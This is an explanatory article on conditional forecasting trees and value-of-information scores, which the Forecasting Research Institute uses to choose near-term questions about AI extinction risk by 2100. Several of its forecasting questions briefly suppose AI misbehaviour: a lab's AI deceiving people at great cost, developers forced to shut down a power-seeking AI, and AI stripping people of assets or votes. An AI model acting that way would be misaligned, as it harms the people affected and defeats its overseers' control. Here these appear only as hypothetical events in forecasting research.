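# Conditional forecasting trees and value-of-information scores for choosing questions about AI extinction risk

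## Why forecasters look for nearer questions about AI extinction

A conditional forecasting tree is a diagram of linked probability estimates. It starts from a distant event and branches into nearer events whose outcomes would raise or lower the estimate for the distant one. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people forecast and how they could do it better, began working with such trees in 2022. They applied them in particular to the question of whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by 2100. They also score each nearer question by how far its answer should move a forecaster's belief. They hope to learn which questions about AI over the next few years are worth asking.

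### Two groups, two estimates

The interest in nearer questions owes a good deal to a disagreement that FRI measured in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, among them nuclear war, pathogens and AI. Some were experts on these threats. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolve soon. (A question resolves when events supply its answer and someone can score the forecasts.)

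Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts together with FRI, gives the median estimates that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by each of three dates:

| By the year | Superforecasters (88 people) | AI experts (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both are small, but a 3% chance of human extinction would justify a very different effort from a chance of one in 260.

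Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for good arguments. The researchers find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence as an ideal reasoner would, but less so if people look for confirmation when any embarrassing result is far off. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. This is suggestive, but people who expect AI to become dangerous only after it becomes very capable would produce the same pattern without any bias.

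Nobody could check the answers to the long-run questions, so the organisers tried to reward care through reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting what the other participants will say. The best fifth at this task gave lower extinction estimates for 2100, with a median of 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among 5 AI experts. Hadshar advises caution in treating this as support for the low estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well.

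Waiting until 2100 would take nearly eight decades and do little to settle which forecast was better. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The superforecasters' median probability of survival was 99.62% and the experts' was 97%. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would, if humanity survived, give the superforecasters' estimate a probability of about 50.7%. Because both groups thought survival likely, observing it would barely distinguish their forecasts, so any progress has to come from other questions.

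### The ultimate question

FRI uses the term "ultimate question", written U, for the distant question that all the others are meant to inform. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), U is whether the global human population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.

"At any time" means that a later recovery would not change a yes into a no. A proximate cause is a direct cause rather than a remote contribution, though AI need not be the only one. A disaster that left ten thousand survivors would count as a no, as would AI systems taking all power from humans but leaving them alive. FRI's adversarial collaboration, a structured debate between people who disagree, used a broader event, existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and a collapse of civilisation without recovery. Its percentages are therefore for a somewhat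 different question from the tournament's.

The participants also differ between studies. McCaslin and colleagues recruited experts who were highly concerned about AI and who put U at 17% on average, compared with a median of 3% in the tournament. The two camps in the tree study are best described as concerned experts and skeptical superforecasters, and neither is a representative sample of its profession.

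### Nearer questions

A crux question, or crux, written c, is a nearer question whose answer would change someone's estimate of U. McCaslin and colleagues give an example from climate change. If the ultimate question is whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100, the average global temperature in 2040 would be a useful crux. It wouldn't settle the ultimate question, but it will be known decades earlier and anyone can look it up.

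Not every related question is useful. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) gives three candidates for someone who wants to know whether the United States will enter a recession in the next two years. A good one is whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or contract within six months, which is concrete and economically relevant. Whether the Democratic Party will win the House may also be informative, but less directly. Whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" sounds the most relevant but is the worst of the three, because two people could look at the same figures and disagree about the answer.

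To say how much a crux matters, a forecaster needs conditional probabilities. P(U|c) is the probability of U given that c happens, and P(U|not c) is the probability of U given that it does not. Suppose Ana is taking a train to the airport. U is the event that she misses her flight, and c is the event that the train runs late. She thinks the train has a 20% chance of being late. If it is late she gives herself a 40% chance of missing the flight, and if it is on time, 5%. Her overall estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

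P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

P(U) = 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 5% = 8% + 4% = 12%

This is the law of total probability. If Ana had given a 30% chance of missing her flight and kept her other three numbers, the four would have been inconsistent, and she would have had to change at least one.

The rule also limits how beliefs can change. Ana's estimate of 12% must lie between 5% and 40%, so if a late train would raise it, a punctual train must lower it. The drop is smaller because she mostly expected the train to be on time. Her estimate has an 80% chance of falling by 7 points and a 20% chance of rising by 28, so the expected change is zero. Anyone who expects the answer to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

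P(U|c) can never exceed P(U) divided by P(c), which tightly limits how far an event can raise a low estimate of U. If a superforecaster at the tournament median of 0.38% considers some alarming event 50% likely, its occurrence could raise their estimate to at most 0.76%, even if its absence would remove the risk completely. If they consider the event 10% likely, the maximum is 3.8%. So a skeptic can coherently expect a large increase in their estimate only from an event they consider improbable.

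### How to read a tree

A tree applies the same arithmetic several times over. Ana's can have a second question, which she would ask only if the train were late:

```
Ana misses her flight: 12%
|
+-- train late (20%): 40%
|     |
|     +-- long security queue (50%): 60%
|     |
|     +-- short security queue (50%): 20%
|
+-- train on time (80%): 5%
```

Each line gives an event, its chance in brackets, and the updated estimate of the final outcome. A line applies only if everything above it on the same branch has happened. The 50% for a long queue therefore holds only if the train was late, and the chance of both is 0.20 × 50%, or 10%. The averaging rule has to hold at every fork. The 60% and 20% average to 40%, and the 40% and 5% above them, weighted by the chances of their branches, average to 12%.

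Trees in the FRI work often have multipliers on their branches. Dividing P(U|c) by P(U) gives the relative risk, the factor by which the estimate changes if c happens. For Ana's late train it is 40 / 12, about 3.3. McCaslin and colleagues explain their version with invented numbers about an infection. Learning that someone has been vaccinated halves the estimate, and then learning that the person has been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. An estimate that began at 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

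A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a standard way to represent events whose probabilities depend on one another. Building a full network takes training, but McCaslin and colleagues found that their interviewees could learn the necessary basics of conditional trees in about ten minutes, which matters when the experts know AI but not statistics.

For the extinction question, the researchers drew a tree of three events for the concerned experts. The first is that, by 2030, AI systems strip a sizeable part of some country's population of assets, votes, freedom of movement or something similar. The second is that, by 2050, developers have to disable or destroy an AI system that has sought power, at a cost of more than $5 million. The third is that, by 2070, nobody has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level abilities in all areas, that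 passes tests of being aligned with human aims. Because different experts had answered different questions, the researchers calculated the percentages at the bottom of the tree by multiplying the group's average P(U) of 17% by the average relative risk for each event, so the results may not match any single expert's view.

Interviewees chose events that would change their estimate of extinction risk if they learned of them, whether or not those events would cause extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Aldred asked why the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot (a serious but survivable incident) than without one, since an incident might frighten governments into action. The researchers agreed that this was possible, and added that only four to six experts had forecast each event. In the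 adversarial collaboration, a differently worded warning shot, one with many deaths or large damage, had lowered the concerned group's estimate. A conditional probability combines what the event reveals about the danger with how people would respond to it, so it can be higher or lower than the original estimate.

### Three jobs for a crux question

"Useful" can mean at least three things when people disagree, and a question may be useful in one way and no good in another.

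A crux question can inform one person, as when Ana wants to know about her train regardless of what anyone else believes. FRI scores this with the value of information (VOI), which measures how much one person expects the answer to change their belief about U.

A nearer question can also narrow the gap between two camps, though this is harder. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, defining it as AI that can cheaply substitute for human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. These figures are rough, because only some participants answered, including 23 AI experts, and the follow-up defined extinction more loosely. Both groups would learn a good deal from the arrival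 of AGI, but the gap between them would grow from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. If AGI failed to arrive, both estimates would fall and the gap would probably shrink. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to a question should change the disagreement between two forecasters. FRI cautions against expecting too much, because if a single question could bring the camps together, they would probably disagree less already.

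Finally, the answer to a nearer question may be evidence about which camp has the better view of the world, even if neither camp thought the question had any bearing on extinction. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and the domain experts 8.6%. Both groups thought it unlikely, but the experts' forecast was better on this one question.

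FRI compared each person's accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved with their long-run estimates of risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. I don't think this settles the matter for AI, and neither do FRI's researchers, who are waiting for the next wave of questions in 2030. Many of the 38 concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and people with opposite views of AI can score alike on such questions. On the four questions about AI benchmarks, experts had given what occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. FRI leaves open whether accuracy about benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2100.

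Later sections test the scores against all three jobs.

### The work so far

McCaslin and colleagues ran the conditional trees study from May 2022, a month before the tournament opened, until October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, and turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. FRI released the results on 12 August 2024.

In April and May 2023, FRI ran the adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical searched for cruxes over eight weeks. One of the best cruxes they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. FRI published its report on the tournament that July. A paper on the tournament appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*,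 describes the collaboration.

The most recent work is a benchmark that Dai and colleagues published in September 2026. They had eight language models propose cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and then measured how far the market price moved when each crux resolved. FRI's studies had relied on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. The benchmark instead uses actual price moves to stand for changes in belief, which works only where people trade actively on the ultimate question. It also includes only markets that had already resolved, which excludes any question about 2100.

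## Draw up candidate questions from expert interviews

For the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each, asking what might happen in the coming decades that would most change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. A team at FRI then rewrote the answers as crux questions that could eventually be answered yes or no.

### Finding the interviewees

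The researchers hoped to include people who expected advanced AI within 30 years and people who expected it later, and in each group some who put the probability of extinction by 2100 above 10% and some who put it below. They recruited experts by snowball sampling, in which early contacts suggest further ones, starting with suggestions from their funders and their own networks. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, was also the largest funder of AI safety work on existential risk, according to the researchers.

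Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The interviewers didn't ask when people expected advanced AI, but from what they heard, the most worried experts seemed to expect it soonest. To get some lower estimates, the researchers added three superforecasters who had been especially active in the tournament and whose estimates were under 10%.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that they didn't need a representative sample because they wanted to know whether interviews produce better questions. That is fair for evaluating the method. But seven out of eight interviews were with experts, most of them worried about AI risk, so the candidates probably include more events that matter to worried people than events that matter to skeptics.

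### An hour's interview

The interviewer first explained what a conditional tree is and offered $1,000 if the interview led to one of the project's "highest value" questions, but didn't have time to explain how the team would measure value. The interviewee then estimated U. Many hesitated, and one would say only that it was between 0.1% and 50%. FRI's script advises interviewers to press for one overall number and to reject an answer that assumes nobody does anything about the danger.

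Building the tree took most of the hour. For the earliest year, the interviewee spent five to ten minutes listing events that would raise their estimate of U the most. The interviewer read the list back, and the interviewee chose the best event or combined several, added detail, and said what their estimate would be if it happened. The interviewee then repeated this for two later years while the interviewer drew the tree on a screen. Interviewees who already thought extinction very likely sometimes looked for events that would lower their estimate instead.

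The researchers label each event with two letters for the interviewee and two digits for the year. Interviewee CX, for example, supplied three:

- CX30: by 2030, AI locks many people out of some important part of administrative life.
- CX50: by 2050, AI systems that control things in the physical world kill people, and governments respond feebly.
- CX70: by 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI.

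Interviewees could name only events that they considered at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that earlier events in their tree had happened. This minimum was meant to exclude events that would change everyone's mind but will almost certainly never occur, and it only partly worked. People still tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that some treated 10% as a target. A skeptic can also think an event much less likely than the expert who proposed it does. The superforecasters, for example, later gave CX50 a 6% chance on average. And if three events in a tree each have a 10% chance given the ones before, the chance that all three happen is one in a thousand.

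The interviewers also neglected to ask for P(c), so they could not check it against the floor. They regret this and included the question in the script they published for other researchers.

At first, every interviewee had to name events for 2030, 2050 and 2070, the years in the tournament. This suited people who expected slow progress, but the researchers got less useful material from those who expected AGI soon, so partway through the interviews they began to let interviewees choose their own years. Most stayed near the defaults, but one chose 2027, 2032 and 2037. The researchers didn't always keep the chosen year when they rewrote an event as a question. For example, another interviewee's event, AI systems directing tens of thousands of people like a cult, was placed in 2037 but became a question about 2050.

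Several experts said the exercise made them think in new ways. Others, mostly older professors according to the researchers, wouldn't stick to the format, and what they said was hard or impossible to turn into questions.

### From a loose idea to a question

Operationalization means rewriting a loose idea as a question with explicit criteria for a yes or a no. FRI gave this job to eight question writers, because writing detailed criteria would have taken up the interview time and AI experts aren't especially good at it. A writer drafted several versions of each idea and compared them on a template. The writer considered whether each version captured what the expert had in mind, and whether it could resolve yes when the thing the expert feared hadn't happened, or no when it had. The writer also considered whether anyone would be able to settle the question and how much a forecaster would have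 to keep in mind. The interviewer had the final say, and the team could send the result to the interviewee for comment.

Some ideas could serve as questions unchanged, such as one expert's proposal of growth in the world economy of more than 70% over three years. Others had no obvious measure, such as the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", a category defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The answer to that question would be yes if Carlsmith said by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed.

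CX30, which FRI calls the "administrative disempowerment warning shot", needed much more. The expert imagined a warning in which AI left many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some administrative domain, for example by putting them on a blacklist. The event had to cause significant harm, and the response had to be inadequate, such as a "crappy workaround". In the writers' version, the answer is yes if AI systems do any one of five things in some country by 2030:

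| What AI systems restrict | Share of the country affected | Duration | Precedent the writers cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to money | At least 1% of people, or assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP | A year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime |
| Voting, in a liberal democracy | At least 5% of voting-age citizens | One national election | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
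| Travel and movement | More than 3% of residents | Three months | 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016 |
| Internet access | More than 10% of people | Three months | None |
| Certain housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

This way, people who disagree about AI could look at the same country in 2030 and mostly agree on the answer. The precedents also give forecasters a starting point. For example, the No Fly List covered roughly 0.03% of the US population, and the threshold for travel is about a hundred times that share.

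The losses are harder to see from the title. The question no longer requires an inadequate response, although a restriction lasting a year implies that nobody fixed it quickly. Significant harm is now measured by the number of people affected, which suits frozen savings better than the internet criterion, where losing access to "parts or functions" of the internet is enough. The AI doesn't have to act against anyone's wishes. A government that deliberately used AI to throw out the votes of 5% of its citizens would count as a yes, and someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI might learn little from that. The criteria also don't say whether AI is "responsible" when an official approves every restriction that the software recommends.

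CX50 does include the feeble response. It resolves yes only if AI kills more than a million people within a year, a panel decides that no human in charge intended the deaths, and within two years a panel also judges that the world's response has cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%.

### Where to put the threshold

The writers tried to stay close to the expert's meaning and to make the answer as informative as possible, so they moved thresholds or dropped conditions when one answer looked almost certain.

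The reason is easiest to see with Ana, who has a 12% chance of missing her flight. Suppose she can decide how late the train has to be before it counts as late:

| Threshold for "late" | Chance the train is late | Her estimate if it is | Her estimate if it isn't | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% | 12.5% | 2.5% | About 1 point |
| 20 minutes | 20% | 40% | 5% | About 11 points |
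| 2 hours | 1% | 100% | 11.1% | About 2 points |

The last column multiplies the size of each possible change by its probability and adds the results. For the 20-minute threshold, it is 0.20 × 28 + 0.80 × 7, or 11.2. All three rows describe the same beliefs about the same train. With a one-minute threshold she almost always gets the answer she expected, and with a two-hour threshold she learns a lot one time in a hundred and almost nothing otherwise.

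FRI mostly had to make questions more probable, because the interviewees had preferred dramatic events. Often this meant removing a condition, which also made the question easier to read. However, an expert who said that a rare disaster would change their mind may not feel the same about the milder, more likely event that replaced it.

Molly Hickman's *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025) adds that a crux's criteria should not overlap with those of U. For example, "AI causes extinction and the stock market falls" would be very informative about extinction, but only because it already includes extinction.

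### Either/or and both/and

Many of the finished questions combine several conditions. When any one condition is enough for a yes, as in CX30, a yes becomes more likely but less specific. EX50, a question for 2050, resolves yes if AI does 90% of an executive's job at a major company, or if research productivity rises above its 1930 level. The second condition doesn't mention AI. To say how a yes would change their estimate, a forecaster must average over quite different scenarios.

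Requiring every condition has the opposite effect, making a yes specific and less likely while a no can come about in several ways. VL70 combines very high spending on computing for AI, a panel's view that alignment is difficult, and little attention to AI safety in the US Congress. A no could mean that the panel judged alignment manageable, that Congress paid more attention to AI safety, or that spending never reached the threshold.

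Negation can hide this structure. For CX70, an aligned AGI must do well on tests of general knowledge, programming and alignment, and have the confidence of safety researchers. Because CX70 is about the absence of such a system, the answer is yes if every system fails at least one of these requirements. That includes both a world full of dangerous AGI and a world without AGI.

Of the 25 questions that FRI classed as alignment questions, ten combined different themes, eight with "and" and two with "or". McCaslin and colleagues think that most of the very best questions are probably combinations, because separate forecasts for two conditions don't show how they interact. They have a point, since a disaster may be alarming mainly when governments ignore it. But a combined question gives only one yes or no, so it can never be more informative than the answers to each of its parts, and a poor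 combination can be less informative than one part alone.

### What the interviews produced

In its published list, FRI marked 15 of its 75 question ideas as not completed, three of them because they were too similar to another. That left about 60 that were fully worded.

To see whether the topics were unusual, the researchers collected 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms, about 95% of them from two sites: Metaculus, where people post forecasts, and Manifold, where they trade on outcomes. Three members of the FRI team had separately sorted the 75 interview questions into categories of their own devising, and a statistical technique for finding common patterns, principal component analysis, helped reduce these to four. A question can belong to more than one:

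| Topic | Interview questions (of 75) | Platform questions (of 265) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (AI capabilities and investment) | 44 (59%) | 191 (72%) |
| Social, political and economic | 29 (39%) | 131 (49%) |
| Alignment | 25 (33%) | 47 (18%) |
| Harms from AI | 25 (33%) | 27 (10%) |

Harms are more than three times as common among the interview questions as among the platforms' questions. Some of the difference must come from the instructions, because the interviewees had to name events that would make extinction more likely and the platforms' users did not. Experts who worry about misaligned AI are also bound to bring up alignment, as 15 of the 21 did.

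A question on a familiar topic can still be new, and a question on a neglected topic can duplicate one that already exists. McCaslin compared the alignment ideas with the platform questions that shared a theme with them and gave each a score from 0, completely covered by an existing question, to 1, completely new:

| Score | Alignment ideas (of 31) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 |
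| 1 | 5 |

The original ideas averaged 0.67. The only idea to score 0 was an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $1 billion, because a platform already had a close match. Ideas about how AI developers regard safety work were among the most novel. The finished questions averaged 0.71, but their individual scores matched those of the original ideas only about 40% of the time, so rewriting made some ideas more distinctive and others less.

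These ratings are weak evidence because McCaslin, the only rater, had conducted 11 of the 24 interviews and helped write the questions. The team also chose alignment for this exercise because the interviews had produced many more alignment questions than the platforms had, so novel questions were more likely there than in other areas. McCaslin and colleagues call the procedure highly subjective.

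### Other places to find candidates

Forecasting platforms are the easiest source, since they already have hundreds of questions. Their users choose subjects that are interesting in themselves, such as whether a language model will beat a chess grandmaster or whether AI will make a good feature film. The resolution criteria can also be loose. One Manifold question asked whether Americans will consider AI a bigger existential risk than climate change, and its creator planned to decide the answer subjectively unless a poll turned up. Experts could improve the questions by taking part, but McCaslin and colleagues doubt that many will, because experts' time is expensive and points on a website mean little to them.

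*Issue Decomposition* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2022) describes another method, which the forecasting company Cultivate Labs developed from techniques used in US intelligence. Analysts divide an issue into the forces that drive it, look for signals (specific events or figures that show where each force is heading), and turn those signals into forecasting questions. This covers the subject more evenly than asking people what would alarm them most, but analysts can complete the breakdown without anyone saying how far a signal would move their estimate, which FRI interviews are meant to find out.

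Opposed camps can also write questions together, as in the adversarial collaboration described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Unlike someone interviewed alone, each participant has a reason to consider whether an event would matter to the other side, but the process takes far more time. In both projects, McCaslin and colleagues saw that skeptics favoured questions about concrete harms, while concerned people favoured questions about advanced capabilities and alignment.

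Hickman, who worked on the problem with Rajashree Agrawal, thinks this sort of division can arise because people build their models of the world from different pieces, which she calls primitives. Suppose Arjun thinks in terms of how competent institutions are in general. Two questions about how a government will handle two different crises are then nearly the same question to him, and after one answer he hardly needs the other. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately, so she needs both. Researchers who give both people the same tree can compare their numbers but may miss why they differ.

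She instead suggests that each person build a tree by repeatedly asking why they believe what they do, and then forecast on the other's tree. They can then find out whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or which events go together. The exercise can also change the estimate it was meant to explain. In her example, someone first puts U at 10%, then thinks through a related event and arrives at 13%.

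CX70 shows how this could happen with a real question. On average, the concerned experts said that a yes would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 1.5, while the skeptical superforecasters said it would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the skeptics took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The concerned experts may instead have read it as a failure to align AGI. Five to eight people answered in each group, so the difference could be noise, but the wording does allow both readings.

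Separate trees make forecasts harder to compare, because two people's forecasts are comparable only if both answered the same question, and 24 private trees would be more work to compare than one shared list. FRI's interviews partly took the separate-tree approach, since each person chose their own events. The researchers only later asked both camps the same few questions, which meant some people had to consider events that someone else had chosen.

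### The cost in labour

Most of the work came after the interviews. FRI advises interviewers to spend part of the hour after each interview filling in their notes. The writers then had to draft, review and revise several versions of each question. Judging a question properly took about 20 minutes, so a forecaster who judged 13 spent more than four hours.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full procedure only for important, well-funded subjects. For others, they suggest putting fewer events in each tree and writing up only one or two questions per interview. Leaving out the third event would save only 10 to 15 minutes of conversation, but each idea dropped also saves writing time. They also suggest paying a crowd to propose or filter questions, or giving some of the work to language models. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher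 and colleagues (2026) had models draft 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. They estimate that about 4% of the 1,499 would have to be annulled, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, though all of them were due to resolve within three months.

Even if questions were easier to produce, people would still have to forecast on them. FRI put ten of its questions on Metaculus in August 2024, partly to see whether anyone would, since the researchers suspected that long technical criteria make questions less fun. Earlier, the experts had been happy to talk for an hour but much less keen to come back and estimate probabilities, and FRI ended up offering them a choice between a six-question survey and a three-question survey.

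## Elicit the conditional probabilities and check that they are coherent

In July 2023, McCaslin and colleagues surveyed eight skeptical superforecasters on 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two from forecasting platforms. They also surveyed 11 concerned experts, who each answered only a random few of the questions.

### Three estimates and a fourth

Each person first estimated P(U), and then P(c) and P(U|c) for each crux question. The superforecasters answered the 2030 questions before the later ones and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. They also guessed what the concerned experts would answer.

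The researchers didn't ask for P(U|not c), because the other three numbers determine it. Rearranging the law of total probability gives:

P(U|not c) = (P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)) / (1 − P(c))

Take a skeptic who puts extinction at 0.25% and gives a 16% chance to CX30, the question about AI systems locking people out of money, voting or travel. (These are the superforecasters' averages.) Suppose a yes would raise this skeptic's estimate to 0.75%. Then 0.16 × 0.75%, or 0.12 points of the original 0.25%, comes from futures in which CX30 happens. The other 0.13 points must come from the remaining 84%:

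P(U|not c) = (0.25% − 0.12%) / 0.84 ≈ 0.15%

Deriving the fourth number saves work, but any mistake in the other three carries over into it. Hickman asks for all four instead, which is how the person in her example could get from 10% to 13%. If they thought the event was 40% likely, and put U at 25% if it happened and 5% if it didn't, the weighted average of their answers would be 13%. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Hickman leaves such a mismatch uncorrected and treats it as a sign that thinking about the event changed the person's mind, which makes the event informative. FRI's formula would give the same person a P(U|not c) of exactly zero, because 40% of 25% is already 10%. They would appear to believe that extinction was impossible without the event, although they would have said 5% if asked.

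### The coherence check

If the skeptic had said 2.5% for extinction after a yes, the formula would have produced a negative probability. Multiplying 16% by 2.5% gives 0.4%, so the skeptic would have been claiming a 0.4% chance that CX30 happens and AI causes extinction, but only a 0.25% chance that AI causes extinction at all. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often made it at first.

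The survey software therefore tested every set of answers against one condition:

P(U) ≥ P(c) × P(U|c)

If the answers failed the check, the software prompted the respondent to revise them, but only once per question. The researchers contacted anyone whose answers were still incoherent at the end. The skeptic in the example could satisfy the condition by raising P(U) to 0.4%, by lowering P(c) to 10%, or by lowering P(U|c) to about 1.5%. These revisions express quite different opinions, and only the skeptic knows which of the original estimates was made carelessly.

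That is a good reason to ask people to revise their answers instead of adjusting the numbers for them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a paper on language models' forecasts, describes a similar problem with two forecasts about US elections, 40% and 50%, that can't both be right. Mechanically adjusting them to fit together may improve one and worsen the other. The paper recommends going back to the evidence and reasoning behind each.

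The condition doesn't catch every impossible answer. Suppose a concerned expert puts extinction at 17%, thinks a reassuring event is 95% likely, and would drop to 5% if it happened. These answers pass, since 95% of 5% is only 4.75%, but they imply a P(U|not c) of 245%. To exclude such cases, P(U) must also be no greater than P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c), which is 9.75% here. This second limit hardly matters for skeptics, because their estimates of U are so low that they could exceed it only with an event they considered almost certain.

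Passing the check doesn't make a forecast accurate, since someone who answered 50% to every question would also pass. Still, for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set would score better whatever happened, a result that *Probability Contracts* (2026) attributes to Predd and colleagues. *Probability Contracts* gives language models problems whose exact answers can be calculated, so it can measure separately how much a model's answers disagree with one another and how far all of them are from the truth. Nobody can calculate the right answer for extinction, so FRI could test only coherence.

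### One minute and twenty minutes

The same superforecasters had seen most of these questions two months earlier in the short-fuse round, when they spent about a minute on each question in the full set. The researchers therefore compared the two rounds on POM VOI, a score for how much of someone's uncertainty about U the answer to a question should remove. They lacked one person's earlier answers.

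For the questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the two rounds' scores was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Two people's scores matched well, with correlations above 0.8. For the other five, the correlation was near zero or slightly negative. The group's averages moved a great deal:

| 2030 question | Score after one minute | Score after twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|
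| CX30: AI locks people out of money, voting or travel | 0.26% | 3.55% |
| VL30: revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 0% | 1.68% |
| CQ30: experts consider an extinction-level pathogen feasible | 7.84% | 1.37% |
| ZD30: a leading lab's AI deceives people, at great cost | 1.32% | 0.98% |
| HB30: AI becomes involved in nuclear weapons | 1.66% | 0.68% |
| NG30: AI arms race without a clear leader | 0.12% | 0.26% |
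| EX30: AI makes purchases on its own | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Every respondent gave VL30 a score of zero in the quick round, and it came second in the slow one.

For the questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the correlation was 0.99, but this depends heavily on a single respondent, who gave a very high score in both rounds to CX50, in which AI kills more than a million people and the world responds feebly. One extreme point that stays in place can produce a high correlation even if all the others move. The average for CX50 went from 6.82% to 6.34%. The average for ZA50, in which developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI, went from 1.71% to 1.59%, although some individual scores changed a lot in opposite directions. For the four remaining questions, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

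The probabilities behind the scores weren't stable either. The correlation between rounds for P(c) was 0.37 for the 2030 questions and 0.5 for the later ones. For P(U|c), it was 0.2 and 0.92, respectively. The median P(c) also rose when people had more time, from 12% to 23% for the 2030 questions and from 10% to 25% for the later ones. Perhaps they saw more ways for a question to resolve yes after reading the detailed criteria.

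In the quick round, one superforecaster's most informative question was CQ30, which scored 43%, while CX30 scored 1.8%. Two months later, the same person's CQ30 score was 1.2% and their CX30 score was 25%, which was enough to put CX30 at the top of the group's 2030 ranking. The new answer doesn't look like a typing error. The person gave CX30 a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. These numbers are coherent, since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, which is less than 0.1%, but they mean that half of the person's estimated extinction risk came from cases where CX30 happens. The others gave CX30 an 18% chance on average, and most would barely have changed their estimate of extinction after it.

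The wording of CQ30 changed between the rounds. The quick version was an unfinished draft about experts agreeing that someone could create a virus with a better than 1% chance of infecting at least 95% of humanity. The thresholds for how contagious and how deadly it had to be were still blank, and the second condition was a note in brackets about whether the technology would be available to groups without huge funding, such as al-Qaeda before 2001. In the final version, at least 60% of a panel must agree that an extinction-level pathogen is or will probably be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% must agree that someone could probably make one for less than $5 million in that time. A forecaster could easily have read the draft as saying that terrorists would be able to make such a virus by 2030, which is much more alarming than a panel's opinion about the next 70 years.

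That may explain why CQ30 fell, but it can't explain why this person's score for CX30 rose about fourteenfold, because the wording of CX30 didn't change. To learn whether careful answers are stable, the researchers would have had to repeat the twenty-minute survey with identical wording. Without that, they can't separate the effect of haste from the difficulty of having a settled opinion about such remote possibilities.

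### From separate answers to a tree

Answers to separate questions don't determine a tree, even if they are perfectly stable. Suppose a forecaster says that CX30 would double their estimated probability of extinction and that ZA50 would too. If both happened, the estimate might quadruple, or it might only double if the forecaster would expect ZA50 anyway after seeing CX30. The separate answers also don't show how likely the two events are to happen together. The three-event diagram for the concerned experts is based on separate answers like these, and McCaslin and colleagues call only the superforecasters' version a true conditional tree.

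For that version they ran another survey in February and March 2024, with a follow-up in May. It covered CX30, CQ30, CX50 and ZA50, which had scored well with the superforecasters. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, such as the scenario where CX30 and CQ30 happen and the other two don't. For each scenario, the forecaster estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. That makes 32 estimates, compared with nine when the questions are asked separately (P(U) and two for each question), and the researchers considered it too much to ask of the experts. Seven of the eight superforecasters responded.

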